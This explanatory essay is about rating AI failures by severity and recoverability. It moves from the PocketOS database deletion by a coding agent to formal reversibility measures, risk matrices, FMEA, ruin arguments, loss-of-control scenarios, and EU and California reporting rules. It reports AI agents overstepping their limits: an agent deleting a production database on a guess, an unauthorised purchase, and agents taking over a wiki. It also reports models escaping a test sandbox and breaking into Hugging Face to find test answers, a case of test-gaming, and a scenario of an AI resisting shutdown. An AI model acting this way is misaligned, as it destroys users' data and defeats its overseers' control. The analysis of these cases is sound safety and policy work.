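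A single command then deleted the volume that held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using. According to Crane, it took nine seconds. Railway did not ask for confirmation. Its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but a command sent through the API took effect immediately. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could use was three months old.

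When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible".

The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. When Crane published his description of the incident, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

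PocketOS almost certainly got all or nearly all of its data back, though reports conflict. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the data from recent months, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* described a partial backup with significant gaps. Both closely follow Crane's first account, but on 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes the post and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Two days later, Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back with "all their data". Crane had little reason to exaggerate Railway's success, since he had publicly attacked the company and contacted lawyers.

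Abdelwahab doesn't say outright which copy Railway restored. He says the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failures, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups "look unavailable". According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, the chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in. If that is right, most of the three days passed before anyone started the repair that worked.

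### Why the action alone does not settle it

Whether the PocketOS deletion could be undone depended on more than the command. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, so the same deletion made there would have been easy to undo during that time. Railway has since added the delay to its API, so the same command can now be undone for just as long.

Recovery also depended on what the host was willing to do. In the Railway forum post *Database Recovery*, a customer called persone950 asked for help after deleting a production database by mikstake and received an automated reply that Railway does not recover data lost through users' own actions. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same check of the disaster backups. A rater who knew only that someone had deleted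 a database on Railway could not have said whether it would be recovered.

For this reason, lists of reversible and irreversible actions are unreliable unless they specify the system in which each action is taken. *Task-State Governance* gives deleting account archives as an example of an irreversible action, which is true in many systems but not in one that keeps a copy elsewhere. For the same reason, the Cursor agent was wrong to call its own action irreversible.

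A Swedish television production was less fortunate in October 2026, when a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge* disappeared from a server weeks before its premiere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the season. The broadcaster, TV4, disputes this. Over a single day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said that it knew nothing about any AI involvement, then that no AI agent had acted independently, and finally that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff "and not AI".

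How recoverable the loss is doesn't depend on who caused it. Mastiff's backup system had failed, so the company had no copy of the edit. The raw footage survived, so the season can be edited again, but this will take months and involve hundreds of people. TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. PocketOS, by contrast, got its lost records back in three days, although nobody could have fully reconstructed them otherwise.

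### A formal definition

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, have studied reversibility for years. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) describes the basic version, in which an action is reversible if other actions can undo its effects. This definition gives a yes or no answer and doesn't measure how much time, effort or money the recovery takes.

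Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, define two kinds of reversibility within a budget for actions that can have several outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if every outcome has at least one route back that costs no more than the budget. It is strongly reversible if some plan guarantees the return and even that plan's most expensive run stays within the budget.

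Their example is an AI agent that shops online. It has five states: no item found, item found, item in the cart, order placed but not shipped, and order shipped. Each action costs 1 unit, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Suppose the agent places an order and the user then wants the item back in the cart.

- If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it to the cart, for a total of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
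- If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item first, for a total of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12.

Placing the order is therefore weakly reversible within a budget of 12. It is not strongly reversible within any budget, because the item can become unavailable any number of times before the agent adds it to the cart, and each time the agent has to search again. By contrast, adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1, since the agent can remove the item or, if adding it failed, search again.

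A person rating a failure needs to know how likely recovery is. Weak reversibility only establishes that a recovery might work, and strong reversibility requires a guarantee that real recoveries rarely offer. The type of planning model that Canonaco and colleagues use has no probabilities, but Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions with uncertain results, include them. *On reachability of Markov decision processes* (2023) studies the probability that such a process ever reaches a given set of states. In reliability engineering those states are usually failures, but the same calculation gives the probability of recovery if the target is the state before the failure.

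Under a more practical definition, an action is reversible at level (*p*, *c*, *t*) if some available plan returns the system to its earlier state with probability at least *p*, at a cost of at most *c* and within time *t*.

For the shopping agent, suppose each attempt to add the item succeeds 80% of the time and uses 2 units of the budget, one for searching and one for adding. If the budget allows *n* attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2ⁿ. Suppose also that half of all orders have shipped by the time the user changes their mind.

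| Budget | Chance of recovery if not shipped | Chance if shipped | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | 96% | 0% | 48% |
| 12 | 99.97% | 80% | 90% |
| 16 | Over 99.99% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

With a budget of 16, recovery is nearly certain, though no budget can guarantee it. A deadline can lower the chance of recovery. If returning an item takes a week, the other actions take minutes, and the user needs the earlier state back within two days, no shipped order can be recovered in time, and the overall chance of recovery can't exceed 50% at any budget.

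Reinforcement learning researchers also treat reversibility as a matter of degree. *POLAR* (2026) cites work from 2017 and 2021 in which systems learn to estimate how reversible an action is.

### What counts as the earlier state

Any definition of reversibility depends on which features of the earlier state must be restored, and some never can be. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the time an agent has spent as a sunk cost and excludes it from the state. It also calls an action irreversible if the cost of compensating for it is prohibitive, so the label depends on the budget of whoever has to compensate.

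*Revisable by Design* also separates the agent's own state, such as the text it is working from, from the state of the world. Developers can always return the agent to an earlier point by deleting the later text, but this does not cancel a payment the agent has made. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. That count includes correcting an agent's memory and unwinding a half-finished task, as well as undoing effects on the outside world, which was rarer still.

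*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a strict standard for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent who acted must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS recovery fails this standard even if every record came back, because Crane needed Railway's help and the rental businesses had already spent a day working around the missing bookings.

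Restoring the old state can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file, including cases where someone else had since changed the file. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original contents but erased the other person's work. A merge removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's work if the two were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping changes for someone to sort out. They found the same problem with databases. Deleting a table that an agent had created made the database look exactly as it did before, so anyone who checked only for the old state would count the deletion as a success, even if it destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime.

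### Why recoverability is harder to rate than severity

Recoverability is easy to rate in extreme cases, such as a death, which is irreversible, or a file in the recycle bin, which can be restored. Between these extremes, a rater has to predict whether a repair will work, often before anyone has tried it. On 25 April, the best available rating of the PocketOS deletion was that three months of data were probably gone, but two days later that rating proved wrong. Severity ratings also change as facts emerge, but they mostly concern things that have already happened.

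Waghmare and Sufi provide some evidence of how much these ratings depend on judgement. They sorted 536 software tools that AI agents can use into five classes, from those that only read data to those whose effects nobody can reverse, such as disclosure to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. Of these ratings, 75 (51%) matched the original class, 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class and six put it in a more recoverable one. The differences came partly from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so this was not an independent test. The result also does not establish that people agree less about recoverability than about severity, because the MIT tracker's two reviewers did not agree closely on severity either.

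Recoverability is hard to rate largely because it depends on the victim's resources, which a description of the failure usually leaves out. A deletion that would put a small company out of business might disrupt a large one for only an afternoon. A rater would need to know whether the victim has independent backups, staff who can restore them and enough money to keep operating in the meantime.

The rating also depends on when somebody notices the failure, even if the agent's action and the damage are the same. According to Railway's *Backups* documentation, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. Suppose a customer uses all three schedules, and an agent corrupts some of the customer's records but not the backups. If the customer notices the next day, there is a copy from at most a day before the error. After two weeks, the best copy may be from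 a week before the error, and after six weeks, from a month before. After four months, every scheduled backup from before the error is gone.

Copies that have already spread are a bigger problem, because a backup protects against losing information but doesn't remove the copies other people have. The rater may not know how many copies exist. After the October breach, Railway could say only that the intruders had been technically able to read secrets in at most 1.85% of its customers' workspaces, or about 100,000.

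Whether people can recover from a leak depends on whether they can make the leaked information useless. The owner of a stolen access key can replace it, which makes the copies useless, but a patient can't replace a medical history. A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, can't be made useless either. A developer that releases them can take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers, and anyone with a copy can make more.

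## Combining severity and recoverability in one ranking

After rating its possible failures for severity and recoverability, an organisation still has to decide which to deal with first. Engineers usually rank failures before they happen, so their methods combine severity with probability. Most of these methods leave out recoverability or include only one part of it, whether people would notice the failure in time.

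### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with severity along one side and probability along the other. Each cell gives a risk level, and engineers deal with the highest levels first. Conference slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, reproduce the matrix for MIL-STD-882E, the military safety standard with four severity categories.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
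| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic but improbable failure gets the same rating as a negligible one that happens all the time. Recoverability affects the rating only through the definitions of the severity categories.

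Risk matrices also rank ordinary, recoverable risks badly. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. It can also give the smaller risk the higher rating. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example based on an older edition of the military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the second gets a higher severity rating and so a higher risk level, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much.

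Cox warns that risk matrices can be worse than random when more severe risks are also less likely. For example, a simple matrix might score probability and severity from 0 to 1, and rate a risk as low if both are under 0.5 and as medium if only one is. Among risks whose probability and severity add up to 0.75, one with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 gets a low rating, and its average harm is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. One with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 gets a medium rating, but its average harm is only 0.035. Every low-rated risk in this group does more harm on average than every medium-rated one, so a coin toss would rank them better than the matrix does. AI failures probably follow a similar pattern, since trivial errors are far more common than disasters.

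### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses three scores instead of two. According to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, the method dates from 1949, began in the US military and reached the car industry through Ford in the 1970s. A team lists the ways in which a product or process can fail, such as a headlight switch that sticks in cold weather, along with the causes and effects of each. It then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10:

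- severity, where 10 can mean danger to a person's life without warning
- occurrence, where 10 means that the cause arises often
- detection, where 10 means that existing checks are very unlikely to catch the problem

Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the failures that have the highest numbers. The detection score is the closest thing in FMEA to a measure of recoverability. If an inspector catches a faulty brake before it leaves the factory, the fault does little harm. But the detection score doesn't measure what anyone can do once the brake has failed on the road.

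Multiplying the scores can rank a moderate failure above a deadly one. A deadly failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets an RPN of 40, while a moderate one with scores of 5, 5 and 5 gets 125. Some customers require their suppliers to act on every RPN above a threshold. If the threshold is 100, the supplier has to fix the moderate failure but not the deadly one.

This order is defensible because the deadly failure is rare and the factory's checks usually catch it. But the scores, like other severity ratings, are only ordinal. As Krisper points out, the severity scale runs from annoyances through the loss of minor and major functions to safety failures, yet the RPN treats a 10 as exactly twice as bad as a 5.

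A manual from AIAG (2008), a North American car industry group, suggested not using the RPN as the main way to assess risk. The older method also required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with an "action priority" (AIAG, 2019).

A team finds the action priority by looking up the three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must improve its controls or document why they are good enough. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, action is optional. The priorities below come from the full table in Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*.

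| Severity, occurrence, detection | RPN | Action priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 6, 2 | 120 | High |
| 2, 6, 10 | 120 | Low |
| 10, 2, 7 | 140 | High |
| 5, 5, 7 | 175 | Medium |
| 10, 2, 2 | 40 | Low |
| 5, 5, 5 | 125 | Low |
| 10, 1, 10 | 100 | Low |

The new method is clearly better in the first four rows, where it puts the deadly failure first even though its RPN is equal to or lower than the other failure's. But it gives a low priority to both failures that scored 40 and 125, so the moderate one no longer comes first, but neither does the deadly one. It also gives a low priority to every failure with an occurrence score of 1, even a deadly one that nobody could detect. That is reasonable if the cause is physically impossible, but with a new technology, a team might choose a score of 1 only because nobody has seen the failure yet.

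*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI vulnerabilities into 29 groups based on over 1,200 incidents and scores each group by multiplying likelihood by impact. It then applies an exponential function that gives large risks more than proportional weight. Finally, it adjusts the score for context, governance, technical exposure, deployment and residual risk, but not for recoverability.

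### Why a final loss is not a large ordinary loss

Suppose one AI failure has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a recoverable $1 billion loss, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing an irrecoverable $1 trillion loss. Both cost $10 million a year on average, so they rank equally by average loss.

Over a century, the recoverable failure happens about once on average. People then pay for the damage, work out what went wrong and carry on. The final failure has about a 0.1% chance of happening in that century, but it would leave no later years in which to recover or learn from it.

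The $10 million average leaves out the value of those later years. Suppose the trillion is what a country produces in one year, and after the final loss it never produces anything again. If it would otherwise have kept up the same output for 100 years, the loss is $100 trillion and the average cost is $1 billion a year, 100 times the original figure. If the output would otherwise have continued indefinitely, discounting it at 3% a year gives a loss of about $33 trillion and an average of about $330 million a year.

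Using a larger number does not solve the whole problem, because an average can look excellent even when most people who take the risk are ruined. Suppose many investors each make the same bet 1,000 times, with a 99.9% chance of gaining 1% and a 0.1% chance of losing everything for good each time. On average, they end with about 7,700 times their original stake, but about 63% of them have nothing, and the survivors' gains account for the whole average. A civilisation can't average its results with those of other civilisations, so it should care more about the 63% chance of ruin than about the average gain.

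If each exposure carries the same independent probability of ruin *p*, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Exposures to a 0.1% chance of ruin | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) conclude in *The Precautionary Principle* that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They reason that a small risk that seems acceptable once will seem acceptable again, and that anyone who keeps accepting it will eventually be ruined.

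The conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the risk stays about the same. If the chance of ruin starts at 0.1% and halves with each exposure, the total chance never exceeds about 0.2%, no matter how many exposures follow. The conclusion also assumes that the exposures are independent. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) recounts that before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Even if somebody had put the chance at 0.1%, a thousand such tests would not have carried a 63% total risk, because the first test would have largely settled whether the atmosphere could catch fire in this way.

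For AI, the calculation therefore depends on how much evidence surviving one release provides about the next. It may provide a lot if the new system is very similar to the old one, but it provides less if the new system can do things the old one couldn't, and the risks are then closer to independent.

### Bostrom's grid of scope and intensity

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, ranked risks on a grid that has recoverability as one of its two axes. He describes a risk's magnitude by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. The grid plots scope and intensity.

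| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | Car theft | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines intensity as how badly people suffer, but he separates its two levels by whether people can recover. After an endurable disaster, people can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal one either kills them or irreversibly cripples their chances of living the kind of life they want, so permanent brain damage and a life sentence both count as terminal for an individual. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom argues that trial and error can't work for such risks because nobody would be able to learn from the error.

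The grid separates some AI failures that severity scales group together. The death in the 2018 Uber crash was personal and terminal. The PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent erased a small company's database, was endurable even before the data was restored, because the company was already rebuilding its records.

The grid is much less useful for ranking disasters that are not both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons counts as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, even though it would be terminal for millions of individuals. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category. Bostrom says explicitly that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor. But the objection is fair if someone uses the grid to set priorities, because the grid has no rule for comparing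 a global endurable disaster with a local terminal one.

The grid also has only two levels of recoverability, so a recovery that takes an afternoon counts the same as one that takes a century. According to Torres's *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), Bostrom and Milan Ćirković revised the grid in 2008 to extend the scope axis to later generations. This makes it easier to see how much a permanent loss would take away, but it adds no levels of recoverability.

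### The option value of waiting

Economists can put a price on irreversibility using option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagine officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers cut it down. If the officials don't yet know how valuable the forest is, preserving it for now has an extra benefit because they can still allow logging later.

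Suppose logging would earn $20 million, and the standing forest will turn out to be worth either $30 million or nothing, with equal probability. The forest is worth $15 million on average, so a simple comparison favours logging. But suppose the officials can find out the forest's true value by waiting a year. They would then keep the forest if it is worth $30 million, and otherwise sell the timber for $20 million. Waiting is therefore worth (30 + 20) / 2 = $25 million on average, minus the cost of the delay. It is worth paying up to $5 million to wait.

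Fisher later gave three conditions for option value. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one choice must be irreversible. The decision whether to publish an AI model's weights often meets all three. A developer can offer the model through its own servers first, study how people use it, and publish the weights later. Once it publishes them, it has no way to recall the copies. If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, the delay would have no option value.

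Sunstein, a legal scholar, warns that "irreversible" is ambiguous. Every action is irreversible because nobody can get the time back, and even losing a wisdom tooth is permanent. To justify special precautions, a harm has to be serious as well as permanent. He adds that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from a loss of money, so people may refuse any amount of money for them.

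Sunstein's main concern is that either choice can have irreversible effects. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But money spent on new power plants can't be recovered either, which is a reason to wait until more is known. Fisher wrote that, in the abstract, it isn't clear which reason is stronger. Option value alone doesn't settle the question. Sunstein thinks the evidence on climate change favours acting early because of the size of the losses on each side.

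### Excluding ruin outright

Taleb and colleagues go further and take ruin out of the cost-benefit calculation. They measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. If the destruction lasts forever, the total harm is infinite, and multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity. No finite benefit can outweigh that, so their rule for ruin is to "avoid at all costs". They require anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of ruin to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

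Nassim Taleb and his coauthors restrict the precautionary principle to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would do regional damage and scientists have studied the risks extensively. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross with wild plants.

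The NESS (2014), a sceptics' society, called the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute and biologically naive. Taleb and colleagues answer the charge that they lack expertise in biology by pointing out that nobody asks a probability expert who studies roulette to be a carpenter. This defends their arithmetic, but the arithmetic needs a probability of ruin as an input. Working out whether modified crops could cause global ruin at all requires biology, just as the same question about an AI system requires knowledge of AI.

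The claim that ruin has infinite cost is also doubtful. It assumes that the future would otherwise have gone on forever and that distant years are not discounted. In the earlier example, a 3% discount rate made the cost of losing a country's output forever finite, at about $33 trillion.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) objects that strong precautionary rules forbid too much. He calls weak versions sensible, which state only that a lack of decisive proof is no reason to refuse to regulate. The problem with a stronger rule of "better safe than sorry" is that there are often serious risks on every side. For example, a country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants, as supporters of nuclear power in China have recommended. A rule that forbids both risks leaves the country with no permitted choice.

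Taleb and colleagues reply that their rule applies to very few decisions. Crossing the road is risky, but one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everybody else, and other people may learn from it. They say new technology can still advance by trial and error as long as the errors stay local. They also criticise Sunstein for failing to separate local harm from global ruin.

This is a good answer to the objection that their rule would paralyse everyday life, but it doesn't help when every choice carries some risk of ruin. Suppose that using a new technology has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing ruin, while doing without it has a 1-in-1,000 chance because the technology would prevent some other disaster. If ruin counts as an infinite loss, both choices have an infinite average loss, and the rule gives no reason to choose the one that is ten times safer. Taleb and colleagues prefer removing the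 activity that causes a threat to adding a new intervention, which may have dangers of its own. That is often wise, but it doesn't help with a threat that no human activity causes, such as an asteroid.

A more workable rule would set a ceiling on the probability of ruin and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to choose among the options below it. If no option is below the ceiling, the decision-maker would take the safest one. Aviation regulators similarly limit each catastrophic failure condition to one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The ceiling has to apply to the combined risk of all decisions. To keep the total chance of ruin under 0.1% over 1,000 decisions, each decision can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of ruin.

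Sunstein might accept a rule like this. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) supports extra precautions against both kinds of harm, so he and Taleb's group disagree mainly about how much people should be willing to pay for them.

### Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research made the most direct attempt to plot AI failures by severity and a part of recoverability. They studied loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Published definitions differ on whether the loss must be hard to reverse, so the researchers proposed three degrees of loss of control. Their chart plots severity against persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

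They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that described the chain of events in detail and fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They matched six of these to existing estimates and made their own rough calculations for the other six.

| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios plotted |
| --- | --- | --- |
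| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 |

In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The other bounded scenarios include engineered pandemics, a war and an economic disruption. All four strict scenarios end in human extinction.

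The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion. In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security set $1 billion as the loss at which a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event, and Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation. They convert dollars into a score from 0 to 100 with a logarithmic formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale is $550 trillion, the figure used for extinction. For $1.4 billion, the formula gives 100 × 9.146 / 14.740, or about 62.

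| Loss | Score |
| --- | --- |
| $1 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 34 |
| $23 million | 50 |
| $1.4 billion | 62 |
| $30 billion (smallest plotted scenario) | 71 |
| $1 trillion | 81 |
| $550 trillion | 100 |

Each tenfold increase in the loss adds about 6.8 points. This lets very different losses fit on one chart, but it also makes extinction look only moderately worse than a $1 trillion loss from which people could recover. The $550 trillion figure is only about five years of the world's current economic output, so it leaves out nearly all the later years that would be lost to extinction. The named categories deal with this better than the scores because strict loss of control has its own class.

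A more basic problem is that both axes of the chart show the same dollar estimate, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line and the chart contains no more information than a single list of costs. It can't show whether severe failures tend to be persistent, or how often a failure is one but not the other.

The missing information would matter to anyone planning a response. Suppose one AI failure costs $1 billion a day and people stop it after three days, while another costs $3 million a day and continues for 1,000 days. Both cost $3 billion in total, so both would score about 64 on each axis. Responders would need a faster way to shut the system down in the first case and research into why nobody can stop it in the second. Plotting the daily cost against the number of days would separate the two failures. Stix and colleagues invite others to develop a better method.

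Even the smallest of the 12 scenarios costs about 20 times the $1.4 billion threshold. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers use "loss of control" for disasters well beyond anything AI has caused. They would count current failures as deviations, including one in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without permission after a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

This reasonably describes how the literature uses the term, but it partly results from how they chose the scenarios. They selected works about the implications of future AI progress, whose authors have little reason to describe a small accident in detail. They then kept only scenarios whose cost they could estimate. They note that this may favour extinction scenarios, because the cost of extinction is unusually simple to calculate. The empty area below the line is therefore weak evidence of how common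 smaller losses of control are or will be.

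## How laws and company policies use severity and irreversibility

Laws and company policies set triggers, which are facts that oblige somebody to act, for example by reporting an incident or halting the training of a model. They don't need a full ranking of failures to do this. Incident laws mostly use harm that has already happened as the trigger, while company policies mostly use what a model has become capable of doing. All of them consider severity in some form, but irreversibility appears explicitly only in the EU AI Act's definition of one type of incident and in an OpenAI policy.

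### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report "serious incidents" to the authorities. An incident is serious if the system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. Sidhu and colleagues list these harms and the deadline for reporting each.

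| Kind of harm | Deadline for the report |
| --- | --- |
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | 10 days for a death, 15 days for other harm |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Only the infrastructure category requires irreversibility. If an AI system blacks out a region for a week and engineers then fully restore power, the disruption is serious but, on a literal reading, not irreversible. The provider would have to report the blackout only if it also caused one of the other kinds of harm, such as the death of a patient whose ventilator stopped.

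Under this test, a provider has two days to judge whether a disruption is recoverable, which would have been too little time to judge the PocketOS deletion correctly. A provider that wrongly expects its repair to work will report late. This is a worse mistake than wrongly expecting the disruption to be permanent, which leads to an unnecessary report that does little damage.

The deadlines don't follow severity, since the deadline for a death is five times as long as the one for a disruption that may have killed nobody. The deadline for a disruption is probably shorter because other operators using the same system may need to protect themselves at once.

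Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Almost a year earlier, the European Commission invited comments on draft guidance and a reporting template in a notice titled *AI Act* (2025). But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so providers probably have little or nothing to report under it until those dates.

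Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which they can meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a further deadline from this Code, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. The deadline applies even if nobody has been injured, which suits weight theft because stolen copies can't be recalled.

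### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), any of the following is a "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
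2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control.

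A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The severity thresholds vary widely. One broken arm is enough to meet the first and third, while an autonomous cyberattack that causes $900 million in damage but injures nobody probably would not meet the second.

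SB 53 doesn't use recoverability as a criterion for reporting. Under its first category, a developer doesn't have to report stolen weights until somebody gets hurt, although the loss is already permanent. A report on the day of the theft would give the authorities time to prepare for misuse, but they may first hear of the theft after the misuse has happened.

No official count of reports is public yet. Developers submit the reports confidentially, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains, and the law exempts them from public records requests. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised totals.

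### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

SB 53 had its first prominent test in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with their usual safety filters off. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the service that fetched software packages for them, then moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had reasoned that it might be storing the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

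KQED reports that OpenAI didn't have to tell the state, because SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or do catastrophic harm. This summary omits the law's fourth category, which requires no harm and is the only one that could plausibly apply. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, but not an escape from its own network, so the exemption for tests may not cover the escape. But the category applies only if "deceptive techniques" are used against the developer, and exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception. That seems a better reason than KQED's to think OpenAI had no duty to report.

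OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and then asked California to toughen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to define incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

This definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but would miss other losses of control. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, which OpenAI's agents had taken over. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI's proposed rule might not have required a report,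 because posting on a public wiki needn't compromise confidential information.

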